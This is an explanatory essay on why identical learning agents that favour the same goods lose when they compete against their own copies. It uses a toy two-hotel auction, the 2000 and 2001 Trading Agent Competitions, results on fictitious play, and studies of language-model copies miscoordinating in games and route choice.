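# Why identical learning agents that favour the same goods can all lose when they compete against their own copies

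## How a good choice for one agent becomes a bad choice for all its copies

A bidding agent is a computer program that buys or sells in auctions on someone's behalf. Its designer gives it a method for forecasting prices and a rule for turning the forecasts into bids, then tests it against other people's programs. If it makes money against a varied field, it counts as a good agent. But many people can run the same agent at the same time, and its rivals are then copies of it. Copies run the same program or the same model, though each may serve a different client or hold different private information. They are likely to bid for the same goods at the same time, and when those goods are scarce, they drive up the price for one another.

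The problem dates back at least to the first Trading Agent Competition in 2000, a tournament for software travel agents that bid for flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets. A program called ATTac-2000 won. Its designers, Stone, Littman and colleagues, noted in *ATTac-2000* (2011) that eight copies of the program would all favour the same rooms and finish with large negative scores. A much smaller market can show how this happens.

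### Eight agents and two hotels

Eight agents each have one client who wants to travel. The town has two hotels, the Grand and the Inn, with six rooms each. Each client values a trip at 1,100 with a room at the Grand, 1,000 with a room at the Inn, and nothing without a room. Each agent has already paid 400 for its client's non-refundable flight. Each agent picks one hotel and sends it one bid, without seeing what the other seven do.

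The flight and the room are complements, goods that are worth more together than apart. The two rooms are substitutes, because a client who has one gains nothing from the other. The competition had both kinds of good. In *RoxyBot-06*, Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy (2014) give flights and hotel rooms as an example of complements, and tickets to two events on the same evening as an example of substitutes.

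An agent should base its bid on the room's marginal value, which is how much better off it is with the room than without it, given what it already holds. The 400 it has already spent should not affect the bid, because that money can't be recovered. The marginal value is the full 1,100 for an agent that has picked the Grand and the full 1,000 for one that has picked the Inn, because the flight is useless without a room.

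Both hotels sell their rooms by uniform-price auction, in which the *m* highest bids win *m* identical units and every winner pays the same closing price. In the toy version, that price is the sixth-highest bid, or zero if there are fewer than six bids. The real competition sold 16 rooms at the 16th-highest bid. This rule makes a high bid look safe, because the bidder usually pays less than it bid. ATTac-2000 bid full marginal value for its rooms, often more than $1,000, and the eight toy agents do the same.

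Suppose all eight agents pick the Grand, the better hotel. It receives eight bids of 1,100, so the sixth-highest bid, which sets the price, is also 1,100. The six winners pay 1,100 for a trip worth 1,100, so they lose the 400 they spent on the flight. The two losers also lose 400, because they have a flight but no room. A closing price like this, far above the usual level because there are at least as many high bids as rooms, is called a price spike.

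The choice was reasonable on its own. An agent that picks the Grand when only four others do gets its room for free and makes 700, but it loses 400 if all seven rivals run the same program.

### Dividing up the hotels

If four agents go to each hotel, neither hotel gets six bids, so both prices are zero. The guests at the Grand make 1,100 − 400 = 700 each, and the guests at the Inn make 600 each. Together the eight agents gain 5,200, whereas they lost 3,200 in the all-Grand round.

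Even this split is not quite stable, because an agent at the Inn could move to the Grand as its fifth guest, still pay nothing, and make 700. Once there are five at the Grand and three at the Inn, no agent gains by moving. A sixth bid at the Grand would set off a spike, and an agent that left the Grand would give up 100. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. There are 56 ways to choose which five agents get the Grand, so the market has 56 such equilibria, and the agents do well in all of them.

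But all 56 require identical agents to do different things. This makes the market a case of anti-coordination, where agents do best by choosing differently from one another. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a simple example in which two identical robots stand midway between two charging bays that hold one robot each. Whatever rule the robots follow, they both go left or both go right. Avoiding this requires symmetry breaking, meaning anything that leads identical agents to act differently, such as private random draws, different information or assigned roles.

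Telling copies that they are copies may not be enough to stop them from making the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of thirteen language models play one-shot games, and told each model that its counterpart was the same model. They scored the results so that 0 was the equilibrium payoff and −1 the worst possible outcome. In the anti-coordination games, where players do better by choosing differently, several of the small open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same pick. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. The study left them out of the games with four to six agents because of cost, so it did not test how well a larger group of frontier copies would divide themselves between two hotels.

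The simplest way to break the symmetry is for each toy agent to choose its hotel by flipping a coin. The eight flips have 256 equally likely outcomes. Exactly six agents choose the Grand in 28 of them, exactly seven in eight, and all eight in one, so 37 outcomes produce a spike at the Grand. Another 37 produce one at the Inn, for a total of 74, or 29%. An agent avoids a spike when no more than four of the other seven choose its hotel, which happens 77% of the time. Across all outcomes, its average profit is about 412, which is far better than losing 400 every time but well short of the 650 that an even split would bring.

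Adjusting the coin's odds does not help much. If each agent picks the Grand with a probability of about 52%, the two hotels become equally attractive on average. This is also an equilibrium, since no agent can gain by using different odds, and it yields about 409. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, describe the same dilemma for radio transmitters that share a channel. The equilibria with fixed roles waste nothing but favour some agents, while the equilibrium with random choices treats all agents alike but wastes a good deal. Their solution is a random number that all agents can see, such as a digit of a stock price. The agents learn a different division of the channels for each value of the number, so the advantage shifts between agents as the number changes.

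### When the agents learn from the last round

So far the agents have had no past rounds to learn from. In the next case, the same eight agents meet repeatedly, with new clients and flights each time, and each agent uses the closing prices from the last round as its forecast for the next.

In the first round, all eight agents pick the Grand, which closes at 1,100, while the Inn closes at zero. The forecast profit for the second round is therefore 1,100 − 1,100 − 400 = −400 at the Grand and 1,000 − 0 − 400 = 600 at the Inn, so all eight move to the Inn. Their bids of 1,000 make the Inn close at 1,000, and everyone loses 400 again. The Grand closes at zero, so the forecast for the third round is 700 at the Grand and −400 at the Inn, and all eight move back. After the first round, the agents always choose the hotel that closed at zero in the previous round, and their bids raise its price to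 full value.

Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) point out in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play* that if all agents in a two-action anti-coordination game observe the last round and choose their best response to it, they will swing between all choosing A and all choosing B unless they start out split exactly equally.

Copies of a language model can also all lose by making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, put 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini on two identical roads, where a trip takes 60 minutes if the traffic divides evenly and close to 100 if nearly everyone takes the same road. Each agent saw only its own recent trips. Almost every agent changed roads in every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 60.8 if each agent had chosen by an independent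 coin flip.

Trying to anticipate the crowd does not help the agents if they all do it the same way. Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents a daily tip naming the road with less traffic the day before, and trips averaged 64 minutes. When they added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same information and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Copies of Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction, though they did not lock onto one road.

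Slower learning is a more promising idea, but it has a limit. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a very large population of drivers on two routes who only shift their odds towards the cheaper route after each round. With equally good routes, if a share *x* takes one of them now, the share in the next round is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − ½)))

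where *a* grows both with the speed of learning and with the number of drivers. Close to an even split, each round multiplies the imbalance by 1 − *a*/4. Below *a* = 4 the imbalance simply shrinks. Between 4 and 8 the drivers overshoot, by less each time, and still settle down. Above 8 each correction is bigger than the imbalance it was meant to correct, and as *a* rises further nearly everyone ends up on one route and then nearly everyone on the other. Since *a* rises with the number of drivers, any fixed speed of learning, however slow, becomes too fast for a large enough population. The average trip then costs close to twice what it would under an even split, the worst figure possible. And yet the traffic on each route, averaged over time, converges exactly to the equilibrium.

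### When the agents learn from average prices

The two-hotel example illustrates that last result with simple numbers. Suppose the agents are more careful and forecast each hotel's price as the average of all its past closing prices. ATTac-2000 used similar averages, combined with some starting guesses.

All eight begin at the Grand as before. The table shows what follows, with ties going to the Grand.

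| Rounds played | Average price, Grand | Average price, Inn | Forecast profit, Grand | Forecast profit, Inn | Next choice of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 0 | −400 | 600 | Inn |
| 2 | 550 | 500 | 150 | 100 | Grand |
| 3 | 733 | 333 | −33 | 267 | Inn |
| 4 | 550 | 500 | 150 | 100 | Grand |
| 5 | 660 | 400 | 40 | 200 | Inn |
| 20 | 550 | 500 | 150 | 100 | Grand |
| 21 | 576 | 476 | 124 | 124 | Grand (tie) |

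Let *s* be the share of past rounds in which the group went to the Grand. The Grand closed at 1,100 in those rounds and at zero in the rest, so its average price is 1,100*s*. The Inn's is 1,000(1 − *s*). Subtracting the average price and the flight from the value of each trip gives a forecast profit of 700 − 1,100*s* at the Grand and 1,000*s* − 400 at the Inn. The Grand has the higher forecast profit when 2,100*s* < 1,100, or *s* < 11/21. The whole group goes to the Grand when *s* is below 11/21, which raises *s*, and to the Inn when *s* is above it, which lowers *s*. Each new round moves the average less than the one before, so *s* closes in on 11/21, and the price forecasts settle near 576 for the Grand and 476 for the Inn. The forecast profit is then about 124 at both hotels.

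Every agent actually loses 400 in every round. All eight run the same program on the same record, so they always choose the same hotel, which then closes at full value.

The forecasts are exactly right as averages. If one of the eight agents stopped following them and always stayed at the Grand, it would lose 400 in the 11 rounds out of 21 when the crowd is there too. In the other ten, it would have the hotel to itself, pay nothing and make 700. Its average profit would be (7,000 − 4,400)/21, or about 124, as forecast. An agent that always stayed at the Inn would also average about 124. Only the agents that act on the forecasts fail to earn the forecast profit, because each hotel is cheap only when they stay at the other one.

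The problem is the price-taker assumption, which is that one's own bids do not change prices. Greenwald and colleagues describe it as the basis of RoxyBot-06, which won the 2006 competition, and of many other successful entrants. An agent that makes this assumption treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed and uses predicted prices to represent everything they might do. Among the eight copies, the assumption is true of any single bid, because removing one bid from the crowded hotel leaves seven and the sixth-highest stays the same. But the program's decision changes all eight bids together, and those eight bids set the price. Some forecasts stay true when every bidder uses them, but an average of past closing prices does not in this case.

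Fictitious play is game theorists' long-standing name for a related method, in which each player tallies what its rivals have done in the past and responds as well as possible to the tally. In *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games*, Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2010) analysed a case with two radio transmitters and two channels. If both start on the same channel and the payoffs are evenly balanced, each transmitter's estimate of how often the other uses each channel settles at one half, which is an equilibrium. But the two keep colliding, first on one channel and then on the other, and can do worse than in any equilibrium of the game. With unbalanced payoffs, this cycle eventually ends. The hotel agents' cycle doesn't, because nothing in their shared record ever distinguishes one agent from another.

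Fudenberg and Takahashi trace part of the confusion to the early literature on fictitious play, which treated the strict sequence A, B, A, B as equivalent to a 50–50 random choice. The two differ for an agent trying to predict the next move, because only the strict sequence is predictable. In *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015) formalise the difference by calling convergence weak if the long-run frequencies of play approach equilibrium, and strong if the choices made in each round do. They also propose a fix in which each agent gradually stops computing its best response and instead draws its next action at random, in the proportions of its own past responses.

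Their theorem concerns agents that tally choices, whereas the hotel agents tally prices, but we can still work out what the repair would do here. The copies have spent 11 of 21 rounds at the Grand, or 52.4%, which almost exactly matches the odds in the coin-flipping equilibrium. If each agent now picks its hotel independently with those odds, spikes fall from every round to 29% of rounds, and the average profit rises from −400 to about 408. The agents have learned nothing new about prices and visit each hotel as often as before, so the improvement comes entirely from no longer all moving together.

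Breaking ties at random is a much weaker remedy. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) lists random tie-breaking among the clever measures for fictitious play, but finds that miscoordination remains a general problem. In the hotel market, the first tie comes after 21 rounds, and later ties come about once every 20 rounds. Between ties, the agents lose 400 a round.

### What the losses depend on

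The eight agents lose because they share preferences or forecasts, supply is limited, and each agent chooses before it sees what the others have chosen. Relaxing any one of these conditions can prevent their losses.

Take supply first. With nine rooms in each hotel, all eight agents could go to the Grand every time, pay nothing and make 700 each. (Eight rooms would not do. Under this pricing rule the spike comes as soon as the bids equal the rooms.)

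Timing matters just as much. If the agents choose one after another, each seeing the bids already placed, the first five take the Grand. The sixth sees that one more bid there would cause a spike, so it and the last two go to the Inn. The group reaches an equilibrium without coin tosses or forecasts, and without the agents knowing they are copies. Perlaza and colleagues report the same contrast for their transmitters, which reach an equilibrium if they revise their choices in turn but may not if they all revise at once. Public price quotes in an auction provide this kind of visibility only if bidders commit early enough for others to react. In the 2000 competition, bidders waited until the last minute, which, according to *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011), essentially turned the hotel sales into sealed-bid auctions.

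If the clients' preferences differed, with four of the eight valuing the Inn at 1,100 and the Grand at 1,000, the first round would split the agents evenly, both hotels would close at a price of zero, and no agent would ever have a reason to switch hotels.

Shared forecasts are harder to remove, because identical agents can form them even from private information. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learners that favour the faster road only by degrees. When these learners knew only their own trips, they stayed near balance, with an average deviation from an even split of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. When they all received the same daily report of both travel times, the deviation rose to 0.44. The copies of GPT-5.4 mini had only private information, but they still swung from road to road. In one run they began with 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other, and a round later the numbers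 had reversed. Then all 29 agents on the slower road left it, 19 of the 21 on the faster road stayed, and the split became 2 to 48. This put agents with opposite experiences on the same road. From then on, nearly all of them had the same slow trip in their records and switched together.

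## Eight copies of the winner of the first Trading Agent Competition

The agents in the 2000 competition had more ways to differ from one another than those in the toy market, because each had eight clients with random preferences and could choose between nights as well as hotels. The designers of ATTac-2000 still expected eight copies of it to fail together, and the rules of the game largely explain why.

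University researchers Michael Wellman, in Michigan, and Peter Wurman, in North Carolina, led the team that organised the competition. "This game was designed to be difficult to predict," Wurman said in the University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots*, an announcement published before the event. Twenty-two programs entered. After a preliminary round of about a week, the best 12 went on to the semi-finals and finals in Boston on 8 July 2000.

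### The rules of the travel game

Eight agents played in each 15-minute game. Each had to arrange trips to Boston for its eight clients within the same five-day period, buying what they needed in 28 simultaneous auctions.

Eight of the auctions sold flights. Prices started between $250 and $400, then rose or fell at random by up to $10 at a time. Supply was unlimited and purchases did not affect prices, so agents did not have to compete with one another for flights.

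Hotel rooms were scarce, with the Boston Grand Hotel and Le Fleabag Inn each offering 16 rooms on each of four nights. Each hotel had a separate auction for each night, which made eight more auctions. Bids could only go up, and the 16th-highest set the closing price. Agents could not withdraw a bid or resell a room. During the game they saw the current 16th-highest bid, called the ask price, but not who was bidding or how high the top bids were. Hotel auctions normally closed at the end of the game, though one could close early if about a minute passed without a new bid.

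The last 12 auctions were for baseball, symphony and theatre tickets. Each agent began with a few random tickets and traded them with the other agents.

A client's trip counted only if the agent had a flight in, a flight out and a room in the same hotel for every night between. Its value was then

1,000 − 100 × (days away from the preferred arrival and departure dates) + hotel bonus + entertainment bonus

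The hotel bonus was between $50 and $150 at the Grand, depending on the client, and zero at the Inn. Each ticket added as much as $200 to a trip's value. An agent's score was the total value of its clients' trips minus what it had spent.

*The First International Trading Agent Competition* (Stone and Greenwald, 2000) shows how ATTac-2000 earned its score in one game on competition day. One of its clients wanted to stay from day 1 to day 3, and valued staying at the Grand at an extra $50 and a theatre ticket at $136. The agent gave this client one night at the Grand, an evening at the theatre and a flight home a day early, for a value of 1,000 − 100 + 50 + 136 = 1,086. All eight clients' trips were worth 9,443. The agent spent 5,364 and made 75 from selling tickets, so its score was 4,154. A good score was between 3,000 and 4,000.

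The rules also determine how scarce rooms are. A client can have any of ten pairs of arrival and departure dates. If all ten are equally likely, the average stay is two nights, so the 64 clients want 128 room-nights in total, exactly as many as the two hotels have. But demand is uneven, with about 38 clients wanting a room on each of the second and third nights and about 26 on each of the first and fourth. And since every client's hotel bonus is positive, when the two hotels cost the same all 64 prefer the Grand, which has 16 rooms a night.

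### How ATTac-2000 chose its rooms and its bids

Whenever ATTac-2000 could bid, it first computed the most profitable allocation given current prices and the goods it already owned, which Stone and colleagues call *G*\*. This allocation specified each client's trip, who would use which ticket, and what the agent still had to buy. The agent found *G*\* by integer linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total when the quantities must be whole numbers. The problem had 272 variables and 188 constraints, and the agent usually solved it in under a second. Only ATTac-2000 and RoxyBot, the runner-up, assigned their goods optimally at the end of all 13 games they played on competition day.

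The second principle was to commit late. Flight prices were as likely to fall as to rise, so waiting cost nothing on average. Hotel prices could only rise, so the later the agent looked, the closer the ask price was to the closing price. For most of the game it only placed small bids for cheap rooms, a dollar above the ask price, in case an auction closed early. When the time left was down to twice the length of its usual bidding cycle, it bought all the flights in *G*\* and sent its real hotel bids. (In the preliminary round it had made the switch with a fixed 50 seconds to go. When the network was slow, it sometimes bought the flights and then missed the deadline for the rooms. This largely explains why it scored below zero in seven of its 88 preliminary games.)

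For each room in client *c*'s trip, the program bid

*V*(*G*\*) − *V*(*G*\*′)

where *V* is the value of an allocation after subtracting the cost of anything still to buy, and *G*\*′ is the best allocation if client *c* fails to get its rooms. The difference is the marginal value of those rooms, and as in the toy market it came close to the value of the whole trip, usually more than $1,000.

This works well for a stay of one night. For longer stays, the program bid the full amount on every night, because missing any night would ruin the trip. Suppose a three-night trip is worth 1,100. Each night is worth 1,100 to the agent if it gets the other two, so it bids 1,100 on each and could pay as much as 3,300. If one auction closes at 1,100 and the other two close near zero, the trip's value covers the rooms and the agent loses only the cost of the flights. If all three close at 1,100, it loses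 another 2,200.

The agent could instead have divided the 1,100 by three and bid about 367 a night, so that it could never pay more for the rooms than the trip was worth. But if one night closed at 400, it would be left with two rooms it couldn't use or resell, along with the flights. This risk of paying for part of a package and failing to win the rest is called the exposure problem. An auction that accepted a single bid for all three nights would remove it, but the competition had no such auction. Stone and colleagues chose full bids to give every client the best chance of a complete trip, and accepted the risk of overpaying.

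### Why high bidding paid until most agents did it

Few agents bid their full marginal value in the preliminary round, and those few generally dominated, according to *Autonomous Bidding Agents in the Trading Agent Competition* (Greenwald and Stone, 2001). They won every room they bid on and paid far less than they had bid, because another agent's low bid set the price.

The 16th-price rule explains why the number of high bidders mattered. Two high bidders have 16 clients between them, so they could push a room's price up to their own level only if all 16 clients needed the same hotel on the same night, which Stone and colleagues call very unlikely. Three high bidders have 24 clients, and any 16 of them needing the same room would be enough to raise its price to that level.

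The change is sharp, according to a rough calculation that assumes every client of a high bidder wants the Grand on its preferred dates and has a 60% chance of wanting the second night. With two high bidders, the chance of at least 16 high bids for the Grand that night is about one in 3,500. With three it is 33%, and with four it is 91%.

Other teams saw the high bidders winning and copied them. By competition day most agents, including ATTac-2000, bid high. Prices rose sharply in the last moments of a game whenever a room received 16 high bids, and many agents finished games with negative scores.

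*A Principled Study of the Design Tradeoffs for Autonomous Trading Agents* (Vetsikas and Selman, 2003) later described buying late and bidding high as the dominant strategy of the 2000 game. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other players do, which seems to conflict with all those negative scores. Stone and Greenwald's argument for high bidding shows where the conflict arises. If an agent already has the flights for a one-night stay, winning the room at its full marginal value leaves it no worse off than missing the room, as in the toy market, and winning at any lower price leaves it better off. It therefore gains nothing by bidding below that value, except when its own bid is the 16th-highest and sets the price.

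That argument is sound, but it only applies once the agent has chosen a hotel and a night and bought flights to match. The high bidders made their mistake earlier, when they chose rooms based on ask prices that were still low because everyone was waiting until the end to bid.

### Forecasting which rooms would be expensive

Stone and colleagues kept the high bids and changed how the program chose its rooms. They grouped the eight hotel auctions into four classes by pairing the first and fourth nights at each hotel, and the second and third. The program started with a guess at the closing price for each class and adjusted it as it saw actual closing prices during the tournament. When a room's current price was below this forecast, the program used the forecast instead to compute *G*\*, so it could avoid rooms that looked cheap but would probably close high.

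In the game where ATTac-2000 earned 4,154 points, six of its eight clients wanted a room on the second night, but it bought only three. Four clients who had asked for two nights stayed for only one, at a penalty of 100 each. Three of them gave up the second night and one gave up the third.

The designers did not want the agent to incur such penalties when prices were going to stay low, so it used the forecasts only in games with at least three high bidders. Agents couldn't see one another's bids, but the organisers published the line-up of each game on a web page. ATTac-2000 downloaded the list and checked it against a database of agents that had bid high before. Some people at the competition questioned whether this was ethical. There were at least three high bidders in all but one of its semi-final games and in every game of the finals.

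Hotel prices stayed surprisingly low in the early games on competition day, and ATTac-2000 did about as well as the other leading agents. In the last two games, the auctions for some popular hotels closed at over $400. ATTac-2000 was better than its closest competitors at avoiding those rooms, and finished first.

### The tests against high and low bidders

Stone and colleagues could not tell from thirteen games against changing opponents how much the forecasts had contributed, so they ran a controlled experiment. One ATTac-2000 played seven agents of two simpler designs. The high bidder was ATTac-2000 without the forecasts, so it chose its rooms by current prices and bid their full marginal value. The low bidder chose its rooms the same way but bid only $50 above the ask price. ATTac-2000 used its forecasts in every game, whatever the mix of opponents.

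| High bidders | Low bidders | Games | ATTac-2000's average lead over a high bidder | ATTac-2000's average lead over a low bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 14 | 9,526 | – |
| 6 | 1 | 87 | 10,679 | 1,389 |
| 5 | 2 | 84 | 10,310 | 2,650 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 | 10,005 | 4,015 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 5,067 | 3,639 |
| 2 | 5 | 282 | 209 | 2,710 |

Every lead is statistically significant at the 0.001 level except the 209-point lead over two high bidders. Prices rarely spike with so few high bidders, so forecasting adds little and the two designs behave almost identically.

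The number of games varies because the designers ran enough in each row to reach statistical significance, and sometimes more. This makes a chance difference more likely to look real, but it hardly matters for leads of 5,000 or 10,000 points. The exact sizes of the leads are less certain. In an earlier conference paper, Stone and colleagues list the results agent by agent. In the 14 games against seven high bidders, the leads over individual opponents range from 8,248 to 11,673, even though all seven ran the same program.

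The table gives only differences in score, but a lead of 9,526 implies that the high bidders scored very badly. Even if ATTac-2000 averaged 4,500, near the top of its range in the preliminary round, the seven high bidders averaged about −5,000. They were copies of one another, and the designers report that at least one hotel price skyrocketed in every game they played. This is the closest the experiment came to testing ATTac-2000 against itself.

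The same figures show that high bidding lost its advantage as more agents did it. With two high bidders, each beat the low bidders by about 2,500 points on average. With three, the high bidders were about 1,400 points behind, and with four they were 6,000 behind. The single low bidder among six high bidders scored about 9,300 points more than they did. It probably missed many of the rooms it wanted, but that cost far less than winning them at $1,000 each.

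ATTac-2000 succeeded because it was the only agent in the game with price forecasts. While its rivals bid for the same cheap-looking rooms, it booked others.

### Eight copies at one table

Stone and colleagues did not conclude from these results that the program would do well against all opponents. In the journal version, they write that it "is *not* designed to perform well against itself", and add the warning about eight copies, which they expected to lose "consistently" over repeated games. The earlier conference paper does not include this warning, and the journal article has no table for the case, so the warning is a prediction rather than a measurement. Most of the reasoning behind it can be reconstructed from the rules.

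The copies would all have the same forecasts, because they start from the same guesses and update them from the same public closing prices. Each would also find seven known high bidders in the line-up, so none would switch its forecasts off.

The clients differ, but the scoring rule limits how much this makes the agents' choices differ. Among clients who want to stay for one night, all should go to the Grand if its forecast price is less than $50 above the Inn's, because every client's hotel bonus is at least $50. If the gap is more than $150, all of them should go to the Inn. The clients split between the hotels only when the gap is between those figures. A single closing price near $1,000 can easily push the forecast gap from one side of that range to the other.

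Suppose the agents try to book the Grand for all 64 clients on their preferred dates. Demand exceeds 16 rooms on all four nights, so 64 rooms close near $1,000 each and cost the group about $64,000. Flights, at an average of $325 each, add roughly $42,000. With 16 rooms a night, at most about 42 of the 64 trips can be completed. If each is worth 1,180, the average in the game described above, they bring in about $50,000, leaving the group down about $56,000, or 7,000 per agent. This is in line with the −5,000 or worse that the seven high bidders must have averaged. If the forecasts sent everyone to the Inn instead, the result would be slightly worse, because nobody would earn a hotel bonus.

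The prediction is less certain for a long series of games. Once a forecast averages more than about ten closing prices, one spike moves it by less than $100. The gap between the hotels' forecast prices can then stay in the range where clients with large bonuses choose the Grand and the others choose the Inn. Differences among clients would therefore eventually break some of the symmetry, which could not happen in the toy market because its clients are identical.

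Prices would still spike if the 38 clients were split evenly, because each hotel would have 19 clients on the middle nights and only 16 rooms. Some clients would also have to change their dates, at a cost of 100 a day plus any entertainment they miss, and they will do so only if the forecast prices are in the hundreds. Forecasts based on past prices stay that high only if rooms continue to close high occasionally. If auctions close near zero without a spike and near $1,000 with one, an average of $300 requires a spike in three games out of ten.

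Each spike costs the group about $16,000, or $2,000 per agent. If each of the four middle-night auctions spiked in three games out of ten, they would cost each agent about $2,400 a game. That would wipe out most of a good score but not turn it into a large loss. By this rough estimate, the copies would do very badly for the first dozen games or so and then less badly. "Consistently" may therefore be too strong a word for a long series, although competition day had only 13 games.

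After the competition, Stone and Greenwald suggested enlarging the game until no single agent's bids could noticeably affect prices. This would help an agent that faces varied rivals and takes prices as given. It wouldn't help copies if their number grew along with the supply of rooms, because they would still change their bids together.

### Two agents that spread their demand

RoxyBot and aster, which finished second and third, prepared for price spikes differently, by trying to limit their demand for any one type of room.

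RoxyBot, by Justin Boyan and Amy Greenwald, kept a list called a priceline for each good. Their paper, *Bid Determination in Simultaneous Auctions*, defines it as the cost of the first unit, the second unit and so on. Each cost is at least as high as the one before it. An agent that owns four units and expects two more to be available at $20 and $30 has the priceline 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 30, followed by infinite costs because there are no more to buy.

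The third-placed agent, aster, came from a laboratory at InterTrust Technologies and kept a similar list. It forecast a room's closing price by extending the trend in ask prices. According to Stone and Greenwald, it then raised the cost exponentially for each additional room to allow for the effect of its own bids. Aster therefore dropped the price-taker assumption, at least for its own purchases. Demand reduction means asking for fewer units than one wants at the going price in order to keep the price down.

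Suppose an agent has five clients for the second night, each with a hotel bonus of 80, and it forecasts $50 for a room at the Grand and $20 at the Inn. If it assumes that every room of a type costs the same, it sends all five to the Grand. If it assumes that each further room costs 50% more than the one before, the first three rooms cost $50, $75 and $112.50 at the Grand, and $20, $30 and $45 at the Inn. Its best plan is then to send three clients to the Grand and two to the Inn.

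Stone and colleagues judged that spreading demand like this is "safer in the limit", because it still works if every agent does it. They thought it could do worse when prices stay low, because the agent still sends clients to less desirable rooms, whereas ATTac-2000 would learn that prices were low and book the best trips. Both claims are open to question.

Whether spreading is safe for everyone depends on how strongly the agents spread. Eight copies of the agent in the example would place 24 bids at the Grand and 16 at the Inn. Both hotels have 16 rooms, so if the bids are high, both prices spike. Even a limit of two rooms per hotel per night for each agent is too loose, because eight agents can still place 16 bids. A limit of one room each would prevent the spike but leave half the hotel empty. The ideal total is 15, which eight identical agents with the same number of clients for a night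 cannot reach by following the same rule. Random differences between their clients would help here too. Spreading limits how many of an agent's clients depend on the same room type, so eight agents that spread should lose less than eight that all go to one hotel. But Stone and colleagues report no games among copies of RoxyBot or aster, so this half of the comparison is also untested.

An agent loses little by spreading its clients across both hotels when prices stay low. Moving a client from the Grand to the Inn for a one-night stay gives up between 50 and 150 points. If the Grand's price then spikes and the Inn's doesn't, the move saves nearly $1,000, so it breaks even if this happens in between 5% and 15% of games. An agent that moved the four of its eight clients with the smallest bonuses would give up about 310 points on average, whereas one spike costs the average agent $2,000.

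ATTac-2000's forecasts lead to much the same break-even point. If a room closes near $1,000 in a tenth of all games and near zero otherwise, its average price is about $100, and the program moves any client whose bonus is smaller than the price gap between the hotels. But ATTac-2000 applies the same price to all its clients, so it may move most of them at once, whereas an agent with rising costs moves only a few.

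The results from competition day don't show which approach was better. ATTac-2000 averaged 3,398 points, RoxyBot 3,283 and aster 3,068, and Stone and Greenwald call the top four a statistical tie. The pattern over the day even conflicts with the designers' judgement. RoxyBot and aster should have fallen behind in the early games, when prices were low and spreading was a needless expense, but the leading agents did about equally well. ATTac-2000 pulled ahead in the last games, when high prices should have favoured the spreaders. This is weak evidence, because few games had high prices and the three programs differed in many other ways. RoxyBot, for instance, forecast each price as a single number, and Greenwald and colleagues later described its inability to reason explicitly about how much prices varied as a weakness of the 2000 design.

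Later work suggests that the better bidding strategy depends on the goods. *Bidding Strategies for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (2008) compared demand reduction with bidding on forecasts of final prices when several related goods are sold at once. Demand reduction performed better when the goods were substitutes, and the forecasts did well when they were complements. In the travel game, rooms at the Grand and the Inn on the same night are substitutes, so an agent can spread its clients between them and lose only some hotel bonuses. But the nights of one client's stay are complements, so an agent that cuts back on one night can lose the whole trip.

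## Early high bidders that prosper only while they are rare

In the travel game of 2000, agents lost nothing by waiting, so most held back their serious bids until the last moments. The organisers tried to prevent this in 2001 by changing the rules (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002, *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*). A program that made nearly all its decisions in the first minute then finished first in the official ranking, but only because most of its rivals behaved differently.

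The organisers changed the hotel auctions first. In 2001 the server closed one at random four minutes into the 12-minute game, then another each minute until the last closed at minute eleven. Agents never knew which would close next, so they needed live bids in every auction that mattered to them, but they also learned some final prices while other auctions were still open.

Flight prices now tended to rise. About every half minute, each price changed by a random amount between −$10 and an upper limit. The limit started at $10 and rose steadily to a hidden value between $10 and $90 that differed for each flight. On average, a flight's price rose by more than $200 over the game. An agent needed 16 flights for its eight clients, so buying them all at the end would cost over $3,000 extra, about as much as a good score. But the expected rise grew with the square of the time elapsed, and only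 a ninth of it had occurred by minute four, so waiting until then for the first hotel to close cost about $25 a flight.

### A plan fixed in the first minute

The German company living systems AG entered a program called livingagents, which did not wait even that long. Its designers, Fritschi and Dorer (2002), set out the method in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Successful TAC Participation*. For each client, the program went through every pair of travel dates at both hotels and calculated

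1,000 − flight prices − average past room prices − date penalty + hotel bonus + expected gain from entertainment

It chose the trip with the highest result, bought the flights at once and bid $1,001 for each room. It then traded entertainment tickets but never checked the flight or hotel auctions again.

Control engineers call this an open-loop strategy, because the agent doesn't change its plan in response to later events. A closed-loop strategy revises the plan as prices appear. Suppose a client wants three nights and the price of the middle one rises to $400. A closed-loop agent that hasn't yet bought the flights can shorten the stay or change hotels, while an open-loop agent pays the $400.

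In the 24 games of the final, livingagents averaged 3,670 points and ATTac-2001, a closed-loop agent, came second with 3,622. Both programs' scores varied by more than 600 points from game to game, so the 48-point gap means little. Livingagents also had easier clients, and when Wellman and colleagues adjusted the scores for this, ATTac-2001 came out 60 points ahead. The two opposite designs did about equally well against that field.

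How well livingagents did depended heavily on its opponents. Third-night rooms at the Tampa Towers, the better hotel that year, averaged $174 in the seeding round and $86 in the final. Fritschi and Dorer say that their strategy was less effective in the qualifying rounds, where weaker teams drove prices up. They had counted on the stronger teams to pursue their own profit and not to push up other people's costs. Technical faults also hurt livingagents, which scored zero in 17 of its 305 seeding games.

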